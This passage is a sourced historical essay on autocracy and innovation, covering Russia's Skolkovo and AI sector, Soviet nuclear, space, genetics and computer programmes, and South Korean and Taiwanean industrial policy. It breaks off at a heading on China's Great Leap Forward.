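The Skolkovo technology park could offer buildings, grants and tax breaks, but it could not assure investors that they would keep a successful company. In 2003 the police had arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, who had funded opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison, and the state broke up his oil company, Yukos. Many participants at the St Petersburg forum were sceptical when Medvedev appealed for investment in Skolkovo, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) reported. By 2015 Russian and foreign investment in the park was dwindling. In 2019 the authorities jailed Michael Calvey, an American whose fund had been an early investor in the search engine Yandex, over a business dispute. The main unofficial topic at that year's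 forum was the lawlessness of the security services, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Jailed U.S. Investor Calvey Is the Least of Putin's Concerns* (2019).

The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drove away many of the people such a project needed. MIT ended its partnership with Skolkovo the day after the invasion began. CSIS cites reports that 50,000 to 70,000 technology workers left Russia within weeks. That December Russia's digital minister put the number at about 100,000, or a tenth of the country's IT specialists, but said most of them still worked for Russian companies.

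### Russia's place in AI

In 2017 President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in artificial intelligence would rule the world. Nine years later Russia was not in contention, according to the economist Aleksei Kiselev (*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, Carnegie, July 2026). He describes GigaChat, the chatbot of the state-owned bank Sber, as a niche product mostly for the domestic public sector. VK, which runs Russia's largest social network, had state support and few competitors, yet its shares lost more than 80 per cent of their value in five years. Meanwhile, Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up a company in the Netherlands, Nebius, that won a contract worth billions of dollars to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI.

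Kiselev blames weak property rights and concludes that countries ruled by a small circle are "destined for technological stagnation". Russia alone is not enough evidence for so broad a claim. As he acknowledges, sanctions would have kept a Russian company from winning the Microsoft contract however strong Russia's property rights were. He also says that DeepSeek and ChatGPT are transforming the world economy, yet DeepSeek comes from China, which is also ruled by a small circle. His evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Russian founders did well abroad with skills they had learned at home.

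### War, geography and oil

Graham thinks Russians admire science because it serves humanity and distrust business because it enriches a few. Russell (2014), in a review also called *Lonely Ideas*, compares them to Oblomov, the hero of a nineteenth-century novel, who is full of ideas but finds it too exhausting to get up and act on them. If such attitudes were the main obstacle, they should have held back Russian emigrants too. Yet Igor Sikorsky, who built the first four-engined aircraft in Russia before the revolution, founded a major aviation company in the United States. Emigrants may be unusually enterprising, so his success is not conclusive, but it suggests that circumstances mattered more than attitudes.

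Sikorsky's career is also a problem for Graham's argument. Before he went to America, he tried France, a democracy with secure property, and could not find support there either. Tepavcevic concludes that *Lonely Ideas* is largely about how unusually good the United States is at helping inventors. Graham also starts from Russian inventions that failed, and every country has some of those. To show that Russia is exceptional, one would need to compare the share of inventions that reached the market there with the share in other countries.

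Explanations that leave out politics, such as war, geography and oil, seem incomplete. Wars and revolution ruined Russia twice between 1914 and 1945, and the Second World War killed about 27 million Soviet citizens, but Tula fell behind during a long peace, and so did Soviet industry after 1960. Cold, distance and frozen ports make it expensive to reach customers, though Canada, Sweden and Finland have coped with similar conditions. Oil may have done more harm, because it lets a government pay for imports and armies without productive factories and makes the state's favour worth more than a good product. But oil became central to Russia's finances only in the 1970s, and Norway has both plenty of oil and trustworthy courts, so oil probably made an existing weakness easier to tolerate rather than causing it.

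### Autocracy or missing markets

Graham distinguishes state control, which he thinks can promote technology, from authoritarian rule, which he considers one of the main obstacles to it. Russia's tsarist, Soviet and post-Soviet regimes allow a rough comparison, because all three were autocratic for most of their existence but only the Soviet one abolished private business.

Under the last tsars, private firms sometimes innovated at the frontier. In 1903 the oil company of the Nobel brothers, a Swedish family based in St Petersburg, launched the *Vandal*, the world's first diesel-electric ship, on the Volga. The political system did not prevent this. The Soviet economy grew faster than the tsarist one for a while, but its civilian industry produced few comparable successes. The factory incentives that Berliner described are enough to explain most of that, and they would have had the same effect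 if voters had elected the planners. Dictatorships governed several of the East Asian countries that, as Guriev and Ickes point out, also grew mainly by investing heavily yet avoided the Soviet slowdown, perhaps because markets kept capital out of useless projects.

In 1968 Hungary tried to add markets to communist rule by abolishing output targets and telling firms to find their own customers and suppliers. Twelve years later, Schroeder reports, it had achieved no breakthrough in technology, because the state still owned the firms and managers still bargained with officials. Prices and profits alone were therefore not enough to produce a breakthrough, but Hungary's experience is not evidence of what effect private ownership would have had under one-party rule.

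Some of the damage was directly political. Berliner judged that restrictions on travel across the Soviet border, in both directions, were "perhaps the major reason" for the country's absence from the group of high-technology nations, as Michael Kaser noted in a 1978 review of *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*. Central planning does not require such restrictions, but a government may impose them if it fears that engineers will leave or bring back unwelcome ideas. Putin's Russia has private firms and markets, and online retailers such as Ozon and Wildberries have grown large. The main obstacle now is that no court can reliably stop the state from taking a company, a problem much more closely tied to autocracy than central planning was.

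The absence of markets was also a political choice. The Communist Party banned most private enterprise at the end of the 1920s and kept the ban until the late 1980s, more than fifteen years after Brezhnev's complaint. Voters could not replace it with a party that would lift the ban. Elected governments have also nationalised coal mines, railways and steelworks, but voters could later elect a party that privatised them.

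## Three Soviet programmes: nuclear weapons, genetics and computers

Soviet factory managers avoided new machines, but the same government tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957. It had banned genetics a year before the bomb test, and in the late 1960s it decided to model its main computers on an American design. The same party ran all these programmes, so the form of government alone cannot explain why some succeeded and others failed.

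### The atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were doing good nuclear research before the state took much interest in it. Shortly before the German invasion of 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that about 10 kilograms of the right material would be enough for a bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), the historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* describes what followed. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap, and the German army was approaching Moscow, so nobody acted on the report. Stalin ordered a small research project almost a year later. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) puts the project's staff in 1944 at 100, including support workers.

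Two weeks after the Americans bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, recorded in *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* (1946) that Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for cheap methods, and promised scientists country houses and cars. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Mines in Central Asia used prison labour, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

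The worst shortage was of uranium. In 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough of it, and they did not find the large deposits in occupied eastern Germany until 1946. Soviet scientists also seized 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

Espionage also saved time. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail, and the Soviet scientists copied its design because they were under pressure to finish quickly. He also warned them that plutonium can fission spontaneously, which they could not test because they had no plutonium. The same discovery had forced Los Alamos to drop one of its own designs in 1944. In a 1950 news report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated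 that Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Holloway estimated that espionage as a whole saved "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). These figures are guesses about how long the project would have taken without spies, and historians are still finding spies. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Project* (2019) reports on one who had escaped notice for 70 years.

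Even with stolen documents, the Soviet Union had to build mines, reactors and factories. One reactor had to close for a year, and the enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the 1949 test was two years late. It still came earlier than American intelligence had expected. A 1946 estimate, quoted in a history published by the CIA, put the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953.

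The United States took less than three years from the army's takeover of the Manhattan Project in 1942 to its first test in July 1945, and it started without knowing whether a bomb would work. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's order, with a proven design but in a country that the war had ruined. These starting points were so different that the two timelines do not show which regime was better at the task. Both governments funded several methods of making bomb material at once. Britain and France, both democracies, tested bombs in 1952 and 1960, and China, an autocracy, did so in 1964.

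### How the bomb protected physics

Besides money, the bomb project needed theories that some communist philosophers and physicists wanted to condemn. They called relativity and quantum mechanics "idealistic", meaning that these theories seemed to deny that matter exists independently of the mind. Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, argues that physicists used their work on the bomb to defend themselves. Officials planned a conference for 1949 at which 600 physicists would reject the suspect theories, but it never took place. In a popular story, retold in OBC Transeuropa's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, Kurchatov warned Beria that without these theories there would be no bomb. The story is second-hand, and Kowalski traces it to a conversation with Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin.

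Other evidence supports this conclusion. The physicist Vitaly Ginzburg, who was in political trouble in the late 1940s, wrote that he "was saved by the hydrogen bomb", according to the Nuclear Museum. Pechenkin finds that the ideological campaigns destroyed little research in physics or chemistry, although they encouraged conformity and narrowed what scientists were willing to study.

Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, was Jewish, had studied at Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem, any of which could have ended a career. At a banquet in the late 1940s, a secret policeman who received letters denouncing Khariton told him how many there were, and said he believed none of them. Holloway thinks Beria protected such people only while they were useful.

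Beria knew no physics and did not trust the scientists, so he looked for ways to check their work. When he was shown some plutonium, he asked how he could be sure what it was. A physicist told him to feel its warmth and, if he suspected someone had heated it, to stay all night and see whether it cooled. The 1949 test was easier to check, because even a ruler who knew nothing about the bomb could tell whether it exploded. Afterwards Beria asked a physicist who had watched American tests in 1946 whether the explosion had looked the same.

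### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union also put the first human into space, in 1961, and made the first soft landing on the Moon, with an unmanned craft, in 1966, but it never landed a cosmonaut there. *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race*, in *Smithsonian* magazine, attributes this to how the rival programmes were organised. NASA, the American space agency, ran a centralised programme, while the Soviet one was more like a market in which design bureaus competed for official favour. This is the opposite of how the two systems are usually described.

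In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, approved a competing plan only in August 1964. According to Siddiqi's *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon* (2004), the chief designer Sergei Korolev and other heads of the industry had written the decree for him. Korolev had already fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer, over which fuel to use. After losing that argument, Glushko partnered with Vladimir Chelomei, who ran a large group of missile design firms, and in 1967 the two won approval for a rival Moon rocket. The defence ministry wanted to spend the money on missiles instead.

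Korolev's rocket, the N-1, needed 30 engines in its first stage because each was fairly weak. To save time and money, the programme never built a stand on which to test the whole stage. One of Korolev's deputies resigned over this in 1964. All four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed before the first stage had finished burning. Participants and journalists later blamed the feud between Korolev and Glushko above all. But shortages and managerial gridlock had hampered the rocket from the beginning, as Siddiqi (2014) notes in *Fighting Each Other*.

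The rival bureaus gave Soviet designers a second chance, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. But the bureaus drew on the same scarce money and specialists, and a bureau with powerful friends could continue after losing a competition. Competition therefore used up resources without removing the weaker projects.

Apollo, the American Moon programme, employed about 400,000 people at its peak. Voters and legislators can end such a programme, but they supported Apollo long enough for it to reach the Moon, and Congress funded it under presidents of both parties. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, Congress questioned NASA's managers in public and engineers redesigned the spacecraft. Readex's *Mishin Control* reports that Vasily Mishin, who succeeded Korolev, thought Apollo had gained from its lack of secrecy, which "facilitated the free exchange of data".

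### Lysenko and the ban on genetics

Soviet genetics was also strong in the 1920s, and the government supported it generously. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, gathered seeds from about 50 countries and built a network of plant-breeding stations. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the field lost this support. At the end of the decade, Stalin forced peasants onto collective farms, food ran short, and officials wanted scientists to find quick remedies.

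Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a peasant family, proposed chilling the seeds of winter wheat and sowing them in spring, a treatment called vernalisation. Earlier researchers had found that it could make plants ripen sooner but had not seen it raise yields. Lysenko promised much bigger harvests and also believed that the plants would pass on the change to their offspring, which geneticists knew to be false. In 1929 several leading experts called the method promising but advised thorough tests. In 1931 the government ordered farms to use it without waiting for the tests. By 1935 it had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because chilled seeds germinated less well.

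Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies and made new promises. Geneticists said they could produce new crop varieties in four or five years, and he said he could do it in two or three. Officials who are desperate for results and cannot judge the science are likely to prefer the shorter estimate. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences. The authorities had shot 12 of its 52 full members during the purges of 1936 to 1938. After Lysenko and his chief ideologist, Isai Prezent, had both complained to the government about Vavilov, the police arrested him in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in 1943.

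Even so, biologists went on teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko until 1948. As the criticism grew, Lysenko wrote to Stalin in October 1947 and asked for action against the geneticists. He also promised that a wheat with branching ears he was breeding would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary fields yielded 700 or 800. Stalin replied within days that Lysenko's side had the only scientific theory in biology. Stalin believed that living things inherit traits their parents acquired, and he needed someone to blame for a famine that had killed about two million people after the war. He personally edited the speech Lysenko gave to the academy the next summer.

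The academy met from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made any further criticism an attack on the party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused. The party expelled him, and it took him ten years to return to science.

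Ministries then closed laboratories, withdrew textbooks and had breeding stocks destroyed. That autumn alone, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. In all, several thousand people lost their posts or their rank. At least three biologists killed themselves. The executions had taken place a decade earlier, in a purge that reached far beyond biology, so they were not a result of the 1948 meeting.

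Stalin's death in 1953 did not end the ban, because Lysenko won over Khrushchev with fresh promises. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership against Lysenko, including Zeldovich and Khariton, who were by then too valuable to ignore. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and from 1956 some geneticists could work again, at first partly inside physics institutes. Genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. The ban had lasted sixteen years, with some exceptions in about the second half. Lysenko's followers kept many posts long afterwards, and the man who had chaired the 1948 meeting led the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978.

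Soviet biology was cut off from the rest of the world while scientists elsewhere discovered the structure of DNA and learned to read the genetic code. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much Lysenko harmed farming. He opposed the inbreeding needed to produce hybrid maize, which American farmers had almost universally adopted by the end of the 1950s. But Soviet harvests also suffered from collectivisation, war and drought. Hunger made Lysenko's promises attractive, so accounts that blame him for the famine of 1932–33 largely reverse cause and effect. Some breeders protected their work by disguising it. Pavel Lukianenko used genetic methods to create a productive, disease-resistant wheat, then told the 1948 meeting that he had followed Lysenko's school.

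Almost all the other socialist countries also had to teach Lysenko's mistaken biology, but East German biologists mostly ignored it and Hungarians were criticising it by 1953. Scientists were better able to resist where Stalin had less control.

### The decision to copy IBM

In the 1960s, more than thirty Soviet plants were making computers, and the BESM-6, designed at Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was among the fastest in the world. But most Soviet models could not run each other's programs, and the country had far too few computers. The president of the Academy of Sciences told the government that the United States produced 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the power. In 1964 the American company IBM had announced System/360, a family of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. Soviet officials wanted a similar family, which they called Ryad, or "row".

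Viktor Przhijalkovskiy, later Ryad's chief designer, describes how Ryad was planned in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*. The radio ministry first asked Lebedev's institute to plan the new family but concluded that the institute was not interested. In January 1967 a commission of scientists and officials recommended that Ryad use IBM's architecture, the set of instructions and data formats that programs rely on, so that it could run IBM's software. Mathematicians had also found that programs for System/360 took up far less memory than similar ones for the BESM-6.

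Przhijalkovskiy says that nobody on the commission proposed an alternative, but he had good reason to remember a consensus. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) used declassified archives to show that leading scientists had proposed alternatives, which the authorities ignored, and that ministries put their own interests first. They agree, however, that the leadership relied on expert opinion when it accepted that earlier Soviet efforts had failed.

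On 30 December 1967 the government issued a secret resolution on computers. Many historians believed that it abandoned Soviet designs. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), for example, describes it as a decision to divert resources from domestic research to foreign licences and equipment. The full text became available in 2025, and *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) found that it planned a large expansion of the domestic industry. Factories were to build 24,300 computers by 1975, including more BESM-6s and other existing models, and the state was to build 40 plants and modernise 56. The resolution set aside only 3 to 4 million roubles of foreign currency for samples of equipment to make electronic components, while the computers planned for 1968 alone were worth 432 million.

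The government did not carry out much of this plan. By June 1969 a party official was reporting that funding was 2.8 times lower than promised and that construction was behind schedule. Bodrova and colleagues still think that copying IBM led to the gradual decline of Soviet designs, but they also blame poor planning and weak links between science and industry.

The choice of IBM remained open until December 1969. That year Boris Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers, proposed following British and West German machines instead, because their makers were willing to help. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, supported him. Their opponents replied that IBM had better software and that work had already begun. The minister chose IBM, and Rameev and Sulim left the project. Sulim later said that of two possible paths, "we chose the wrong one", and Cappiello quotes him to support her case against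 relying on foreign technology. But Sulim had backed a different foreign model, so he may not have been objecting to foreign technology itself.

The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. The agency thought Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975 but would probably make only a few hundred. Factories lacked good integrated circuits, partly because the armed forces needed them too, and magnetic disc drives were scarce. The CIA also reported that research was duplicated and that no single authority could coordinate the work. The main plant in Minsk continued to make an obsolete model, which cost about a third as much as a mid-sized Ryad.

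Copying also saved less time than expected. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Western experts judged that the Soviet Union and its allies took about as long to duplicate IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The agency estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It expected the bloc to be using machines in the late 1980s that were comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s.

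The BESM-6 stayed in production into the 1980s, even after Ryad was introduced. The ES-1050, one of the largest early Ryads, could add two numbers in 0.65 microseconds, compared with 1.1 for the BESM-6, but some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation. The Ryad standard still harmed Soviet designs because programs written for Ryad would not run on them, so each new Ryad customer made it harder to return to those designs.

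Copying IBM was a reasonable response to the existing gap. The CIA's analysts called the concept "sound" in 1973. The Japanese firms Fujitsu and Hitachi also built computers that could run IBM's software, and they became serious competitors to IBM. Unlike the Soviet plants, they had to win customers from rivals and could buy Western components and equipment freely. A family of computers based on the BESM-6 would have needed the same scarce circuits and disc drives as Ryad. But copying tied Soviet designers to a company that kept moving ahead, and it gave them little practice in choosing their own direction.

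### Results that a ruler can check

The three programmes suggest that, when a government directs research centrally, a quick and reliable test of success matters more than a clear goal.

| | Atomic bomb | Genetics under Lysenko | Ryad computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A working bomb | Much more grain, soon | Thousands of compatible machines for many uses |
| Outside test | An explosion | Harvests, which also depend on weather and honest reports | Usefulness to customers, who had little choice |
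| Room for dissent | Technical debate in a closed group | Some before 1948, very little afterwards | Open disagreement among experts and ministries |
| Need for diffusion | Very little | Every farm | Factories, offices and programmers across the country |

Stalin needed grain at least as urgently as a bomb, and "more grain" is a clear goal. But Lysenko could explain away a bad harvest, whereas Kurchatov could not have explained away a failed bomb test. By banning genetics, Stalin also silenced the people best able to tell him that Lysenko was wrong. This case strongly supports the claim that central power can make an error worse.

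Ryad supports that claim only weakly. Experts debated the programme for years and reached a defensible decision. The difficulty was getting thousands of factories and offices to make, program and use the machines, which Moscow could not achieve by order. The familiar story that the Kremlin killed a brilliant computer industry with one decree is too simple. So is the belief that dictatorships are naturally good at giant projects, since the United States had a clearer chain of command than the Soviet Union in the race to the Moon.

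## South Korea and Taiwan before and after democracy

When General Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, the country's output per person was about a tenth of America's. Taiwan, which the Kuomintang had ruled under martial law since 1949, was only a little richer. Today South Korean firms make most of the world's memory chips, Taiwan makes most of its advanced processors, and both countries have been democracies for decades. They are the best examples of rapid technical progress that began under dictatorship, though few other dictatorships have done nearly as well.

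### South Korea's drive for heavy industry

In October 1972 Park dissolved parliament and took almost unlimited power. Three months later he announced a drive to build up heavy and chemical industry. He wanted South Korea to export $10 billion of goods a year by the early 1980s, with well over half coming from these industries, according to Kim, Lee and Shin (2021) in *The Plant-Level View of an Industrial Policy*. The government chose six sectors: steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals.

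Park's motives were largely military. In 1969 President Nixon had told America's Asian allies not to count on its direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry, while North Korea had spent the 1960s building one. Foreign lenders doubted that the South could manage heavy industry. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a steel mill because the country "had no comparative advantage in the production of steel", as Lane (2025) recounts in *Manufacturing Revolutions*. The government then found money and engineers in Japan, and the mill at Pohang, which opened in 1973, became one of the most efficient in the world. Sah and Stiglitz's theory predicts such successes where a rejected project can go to another backer.

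The government's main tool was cheap credit. Half of all domestic lending was in subsidised "policy loans", with interest rates about 5 percentage points below the usual ones. Favoured firms also paid less tax and were exempt from most import duties on the goods they needed. The government built nine industrial complexes for them, mostly in remote rural areas.

Park's government attached conditions to its support for industry. According to *From catch-up to frontier* (2024), officials supported several chaebol, the large family-owned business groups, in the same market so that they had to compete with one another. The firms also had to export, and Park reviewed the export figures with ministers and businessmen every month. These figures were hard to fake because foreign buyers, such as a Greek shipping company ordering a tanker, had no reason to accept poor products to please a Korean ministry.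 Soviet planners had no comparable check on most of their factories. By 1983 heavy industry accounted for more than half of South Korea's manufactured exports.

### What the drive achieved

Lane used data from 1967 to 1986 to compare the industries that the government targeted with those it did not. Before 1973, output had grown at similar rates in the two groups. Afterwards, relative to the other industries, output in the targeted industries rose by an average of 128 per cent, output per worker rose by 17 per cent and prices fell by about 10 per cent. The other industries kept growing too, so the gap did not come from depriving them of investment.

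Lane also looked at the same industries abroad, in case heavy industry was booming everywhere in those years. South Korea's heavy industries were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to become competitive exporters than those of countries at a similar level of development.

In October 1979 the head of Park's intelligence service shot him dead. The next military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, ended the special loan rates and tax privileges, but the gap in output remained until at least 1986, and the targeted industries kept gaining ground in world markets. Industries that bought a lot of steel, chemicals or machinery from them also expanded. Lane suggests that the targeted firms had learned by doing, becoming more efficient as they gained experience.

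Lane did not measure what all this cost. Using data on individual plants, Kim and colleagues found that productivity rose in the targeted plants, but too much labour and capital went to the less productive ones. As a result, total factor productivity in the targeted industries as a whole rose no faster than elsewhere. They calculate that it would have been 40 per cent higher in 1980 if this misallocation had not worsened, and they suspect that chaebol were using their profitable businesses to support weak ones.

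Estimates of the overall benefit vary widely. *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy* (Choi and Levchenko, 2021) found that subsidised firms were still larger than unsubsidised ones 30 years after the subsidies ended. An early version of the study put the gain in national welfare at 22 to 31 per cent, according to NBER's *South Korea's Industrial Policy* (2021). The revised version estimates that welfare would have been only 3 to 4 per cent lower without the drive.

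These studies compare industries or firms under the same dictatorship, so they cannot show whether dictatorship helped. Lane gives some reason to think it did. Park's seizure of full power helped launch the drive, and planners chose industries for strategic reasons rather than because companies had lobbied for them. But the policy depended on one man and ended soon after his death. The economy shrank in 1980 for the first time since the Korean War, and the new government blamed Park's policies, as Munseob Lee, one of the researchers on the plant study, writes in *Industrial Policy*. Either way, the firms were catching up, learning to make ships and steel that other countries already made.

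### How Taiwan entered the chip industry

In the early 1970s Taiwan's electronics firms assembled products for foreign companies and were too small to bring in chip technology themselves. In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three state laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). The next year Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at the US electronics company RCA, drew up a plan for ITRI to license RCA's technology. Sun agreed to spend $10 million on it, according to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance*.

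Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan during the 1970s* (2024) reports that some officials and Chinese-American engineers objected, arguing that the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave making and selling chips to others. Sun and his advisers went ahead anyway. ITRI signed the licence in March 1976 and sent 19 young engineers to RCA for training the following month, according to Taiwan Today.

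The plan was modest. The smallest features on RCA's chips measured 7.5 microns, against about 3 microns on the most advanced chips, but the older technology was good enough for electronic watches. ITRI could also tell quickly whether it was succeeding. Within six months of opening, 70 per cent of the chips from its demonstration factory worked, compared with 50 per cent in RCA's own factories. In 1980 ITRI gave the factory and some of its best engineers to a new company, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC).

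Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the US chipmaker Texas Instruments, took over ITRI in 1985. He doubted that Taiwan could design advanced chips that would sell abroad, but thought it could manufacture chips for companies that designed their own. In February 1987 the government and the Dutch company Philips founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to do this, with Chang as its chairman. Martial law ended that July. TSMC began under one-party rule, but it took another three decades to overtake Intel in manufacturing technology, and Taiwan was a democracy for most of that time.

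The National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute* gives one-party rule some of the credit for Taiwan's success in chips, because one-party rule protected expert planners from political pressure. However, the same government, also on expert advice, made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the results were still modest. In chips, ITRI had bought a process that already worked and only had to reproduce it. New drugs had no existing process to copy and took far longer to test.

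### Research, patents and firms after 1987

In June 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's military government to accept a free presidential election, which it held that December. Taiwan changed more slowly, electing a whole new legislature in 1992 and choosing its president by popular vote for the first time in 1996.

American patents are a useful measure here because all inventors face the same office, whatever their own government rewards.

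| US patents granted (rounded) | 1980 | 1987 | 1994 | 2000 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8 | 84 | 940 | 3,300 | 17,900 |
| Taiwan | 65 | 340 | 1,440 | 4,700 | 11,700 |

South Korea's patents rose roughly tenfold in the seven years before 1987 and roughly tenfold again in the seven years after. Taiwan's rose about fivefold and then about fourfold over the same periods. These figures show no sign of a sudden change when the regimes changed. Research spending followed a similar path. In South Korea it rose from less than 1 per cent of output in 1980 to nearly 2 per cent in 1987, and reached about 5 per cent in the early 2020s. In Taiwan it rose from about 1 per cent in 1987 to about 4 per cent.

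Much of what happened after 1987 continued earlier plans. In 1983, Samsung decided to make memory chips, starting with a design licensed from the American company Micron, and by about 1993 it was the world's largest producer of them. Kim Young-sam, who became president in 1993, kept his predecessor's science policy and strengthened the national research projects, according to *Longitudinal Trends in Networks of University-Industry-Government Relations in South Korea* (2009).

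A clearer change came after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when the government adopted reforms that made it easier to compete with the chaebol. Aghion, Guriev and Jo found in *Chaebols and Firm Dynamics in Korea* (2021) that many more independent firms then entered the market and took out far more patents. Independent firms' productivity also rose sharply in industries that chaebol had dominated, compared with other industries. This fits the theory that countries near the technological frontier need open markets more than directed investment.

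Democracy may have helped with these reforms. Kim Dae-jung, who in December 1997 became the first opposition candidate to win the presidency, owed the chaebol little. But elected governments had left the chaebol dominant for the previous ten years, and the International Monetary Fund made reform a condition of its rescue loans. A dictator who needed the same loans might have had to accept similar terms.

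In Taiwan, established chipmakers turned against ITRI. When ITRI began to develop more advanced chips in 1990, UMC's chairman complained that the state was subsidising his competitors, although UMC had started as an ITRI project. The economics ministry ended ITRI's guaranteed budget in 1993, and the legislature halved its funding the next year. According to the National Academies, democracy eroded the protection that planners had enjoyed. But by then Taiwan's firms could do the research themselves, so the cut may have been sensible.

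### Did democracy help?

Growth probably helped bring about democracy by creating large numbers of students, office workers and factory workers, who protested in the streets of Seoul in 1987. If so, the later innovation may have come from rising wealth and schooling rather than from elections. Singapore became rich and built strong research institutes while a single party stayed in control, so wealth does not always lead to democracy, and a country can do advanced research without being democratic.

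South Korea and Taiwan were still well behind the frontier when democracy arrived. In 1987 output per person was about a third of the American level in South Korea and about two-fifths in Taiwan. South Korea rose from a tenth of the American level to a third under dictators, and then to about two-thirds under elected governments. The rise in research and patents began before democracy and did not slow after it, which is strong evidence that neither country needed a dictator to sustain it. The evidence that democracy sped up innovation is weaker, and rests mainly on the reforms after 1997.

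### Exports, enemies and American help

Outside pressures and opportunities kept the two governments from wasting their power. They could judge firms by how well they competed in export markets. The threat of invasion, by North Korea in one case and mainland China in the other, gave rulers a strong reason to want industries that worked. Their alliance with the United States gave them access to American technology, universities and customers.

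None of these required autocracy. Finland and Israel, both democracies with dangerous neighbours, also built strong technology industries. North Korea was a dictatorship that feared invasion as much as the South did, but it traded little with rich countries and fell far behind.

American training was useful only because both governments let people leave and then persuaded many of them to return. Taiwan's science park at Hsinchu, next to ITRI, offered returning engineers good housing and a bilingual school for their children. By the late 1990s about 40 per cent of managers in the park's firms had worked at ITRI. Taiwan was far more open to this movement of people than the Soviet Union, but its dictatorship did not help bring them back. Until the early 1990s the government kept a blacklist of critics abroad whom it would not let return.

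Japan gives the best reason to doubt that autocracy was necessary, because an elected government there used most of Park's methods before he did. After the American occupation ended in 1952, Japanese voters could remove their government, although they kept the same party in power from 1955 to 1993. The trade ministry rationed foreign currency and approved technology licences, and a state bank lent to favoured industries. Japan turned to heavy industry in 1957 and was exporting more than $10 billion a year by 1967. Park took his export target from this example, and Lane calls Japan's experience "less a metaphor than a blueprint" for South Korea's drive.

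Japan is an imperfect comparison because it had built its own warships and aircraft before 1945, so it had less to learn than South Korea. The American occupiers had also redistributed farmland and broken up large business groups without having to win a Japanese election. Economists disagree about how much support from Japan's trade ministry contributed to growth. One study that Lane cites found that the industries the ministry favoured did not develop faster than others.

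Autocracy let South Korea's rulers suppress strikes and independent unions, which Japan's rulers could not do. Suppressing them kept wages down and exports cheap. After 1987, strikes spread and wages rose quickly, but South Korean firms moved into more expensive products and kept exporting.

The generals could also tell companies what not to make. In 1981 Chun's government ordered Kia to stop making passenger cars so that its larger rivals could produce more, and kept it out of the market until 1987. Japan's trade ministry also wanted to keep new firms out of the country's car industry, but in the early 1960s it failed to get the necessary law through parliament. Honda, then a motorcycle maker, began selling cars in 1963. In the 1970s it developed the first engine to meet strict new American pollution limits without a catalytic converter.

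## China from 1949 to the 1990s: central campaigns and local experiments

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled the mainland since 1949. In that time, China suffered the deadliest famine on record, tested an atomic bomb three years later, closed its universities, and then from 1978 began one of the longest economic booms in history. Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, China did not change its form of government as it grew rich, so a likely explanation for its changes of fortune is the way the party made decisions.

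### The Great Leap Forward

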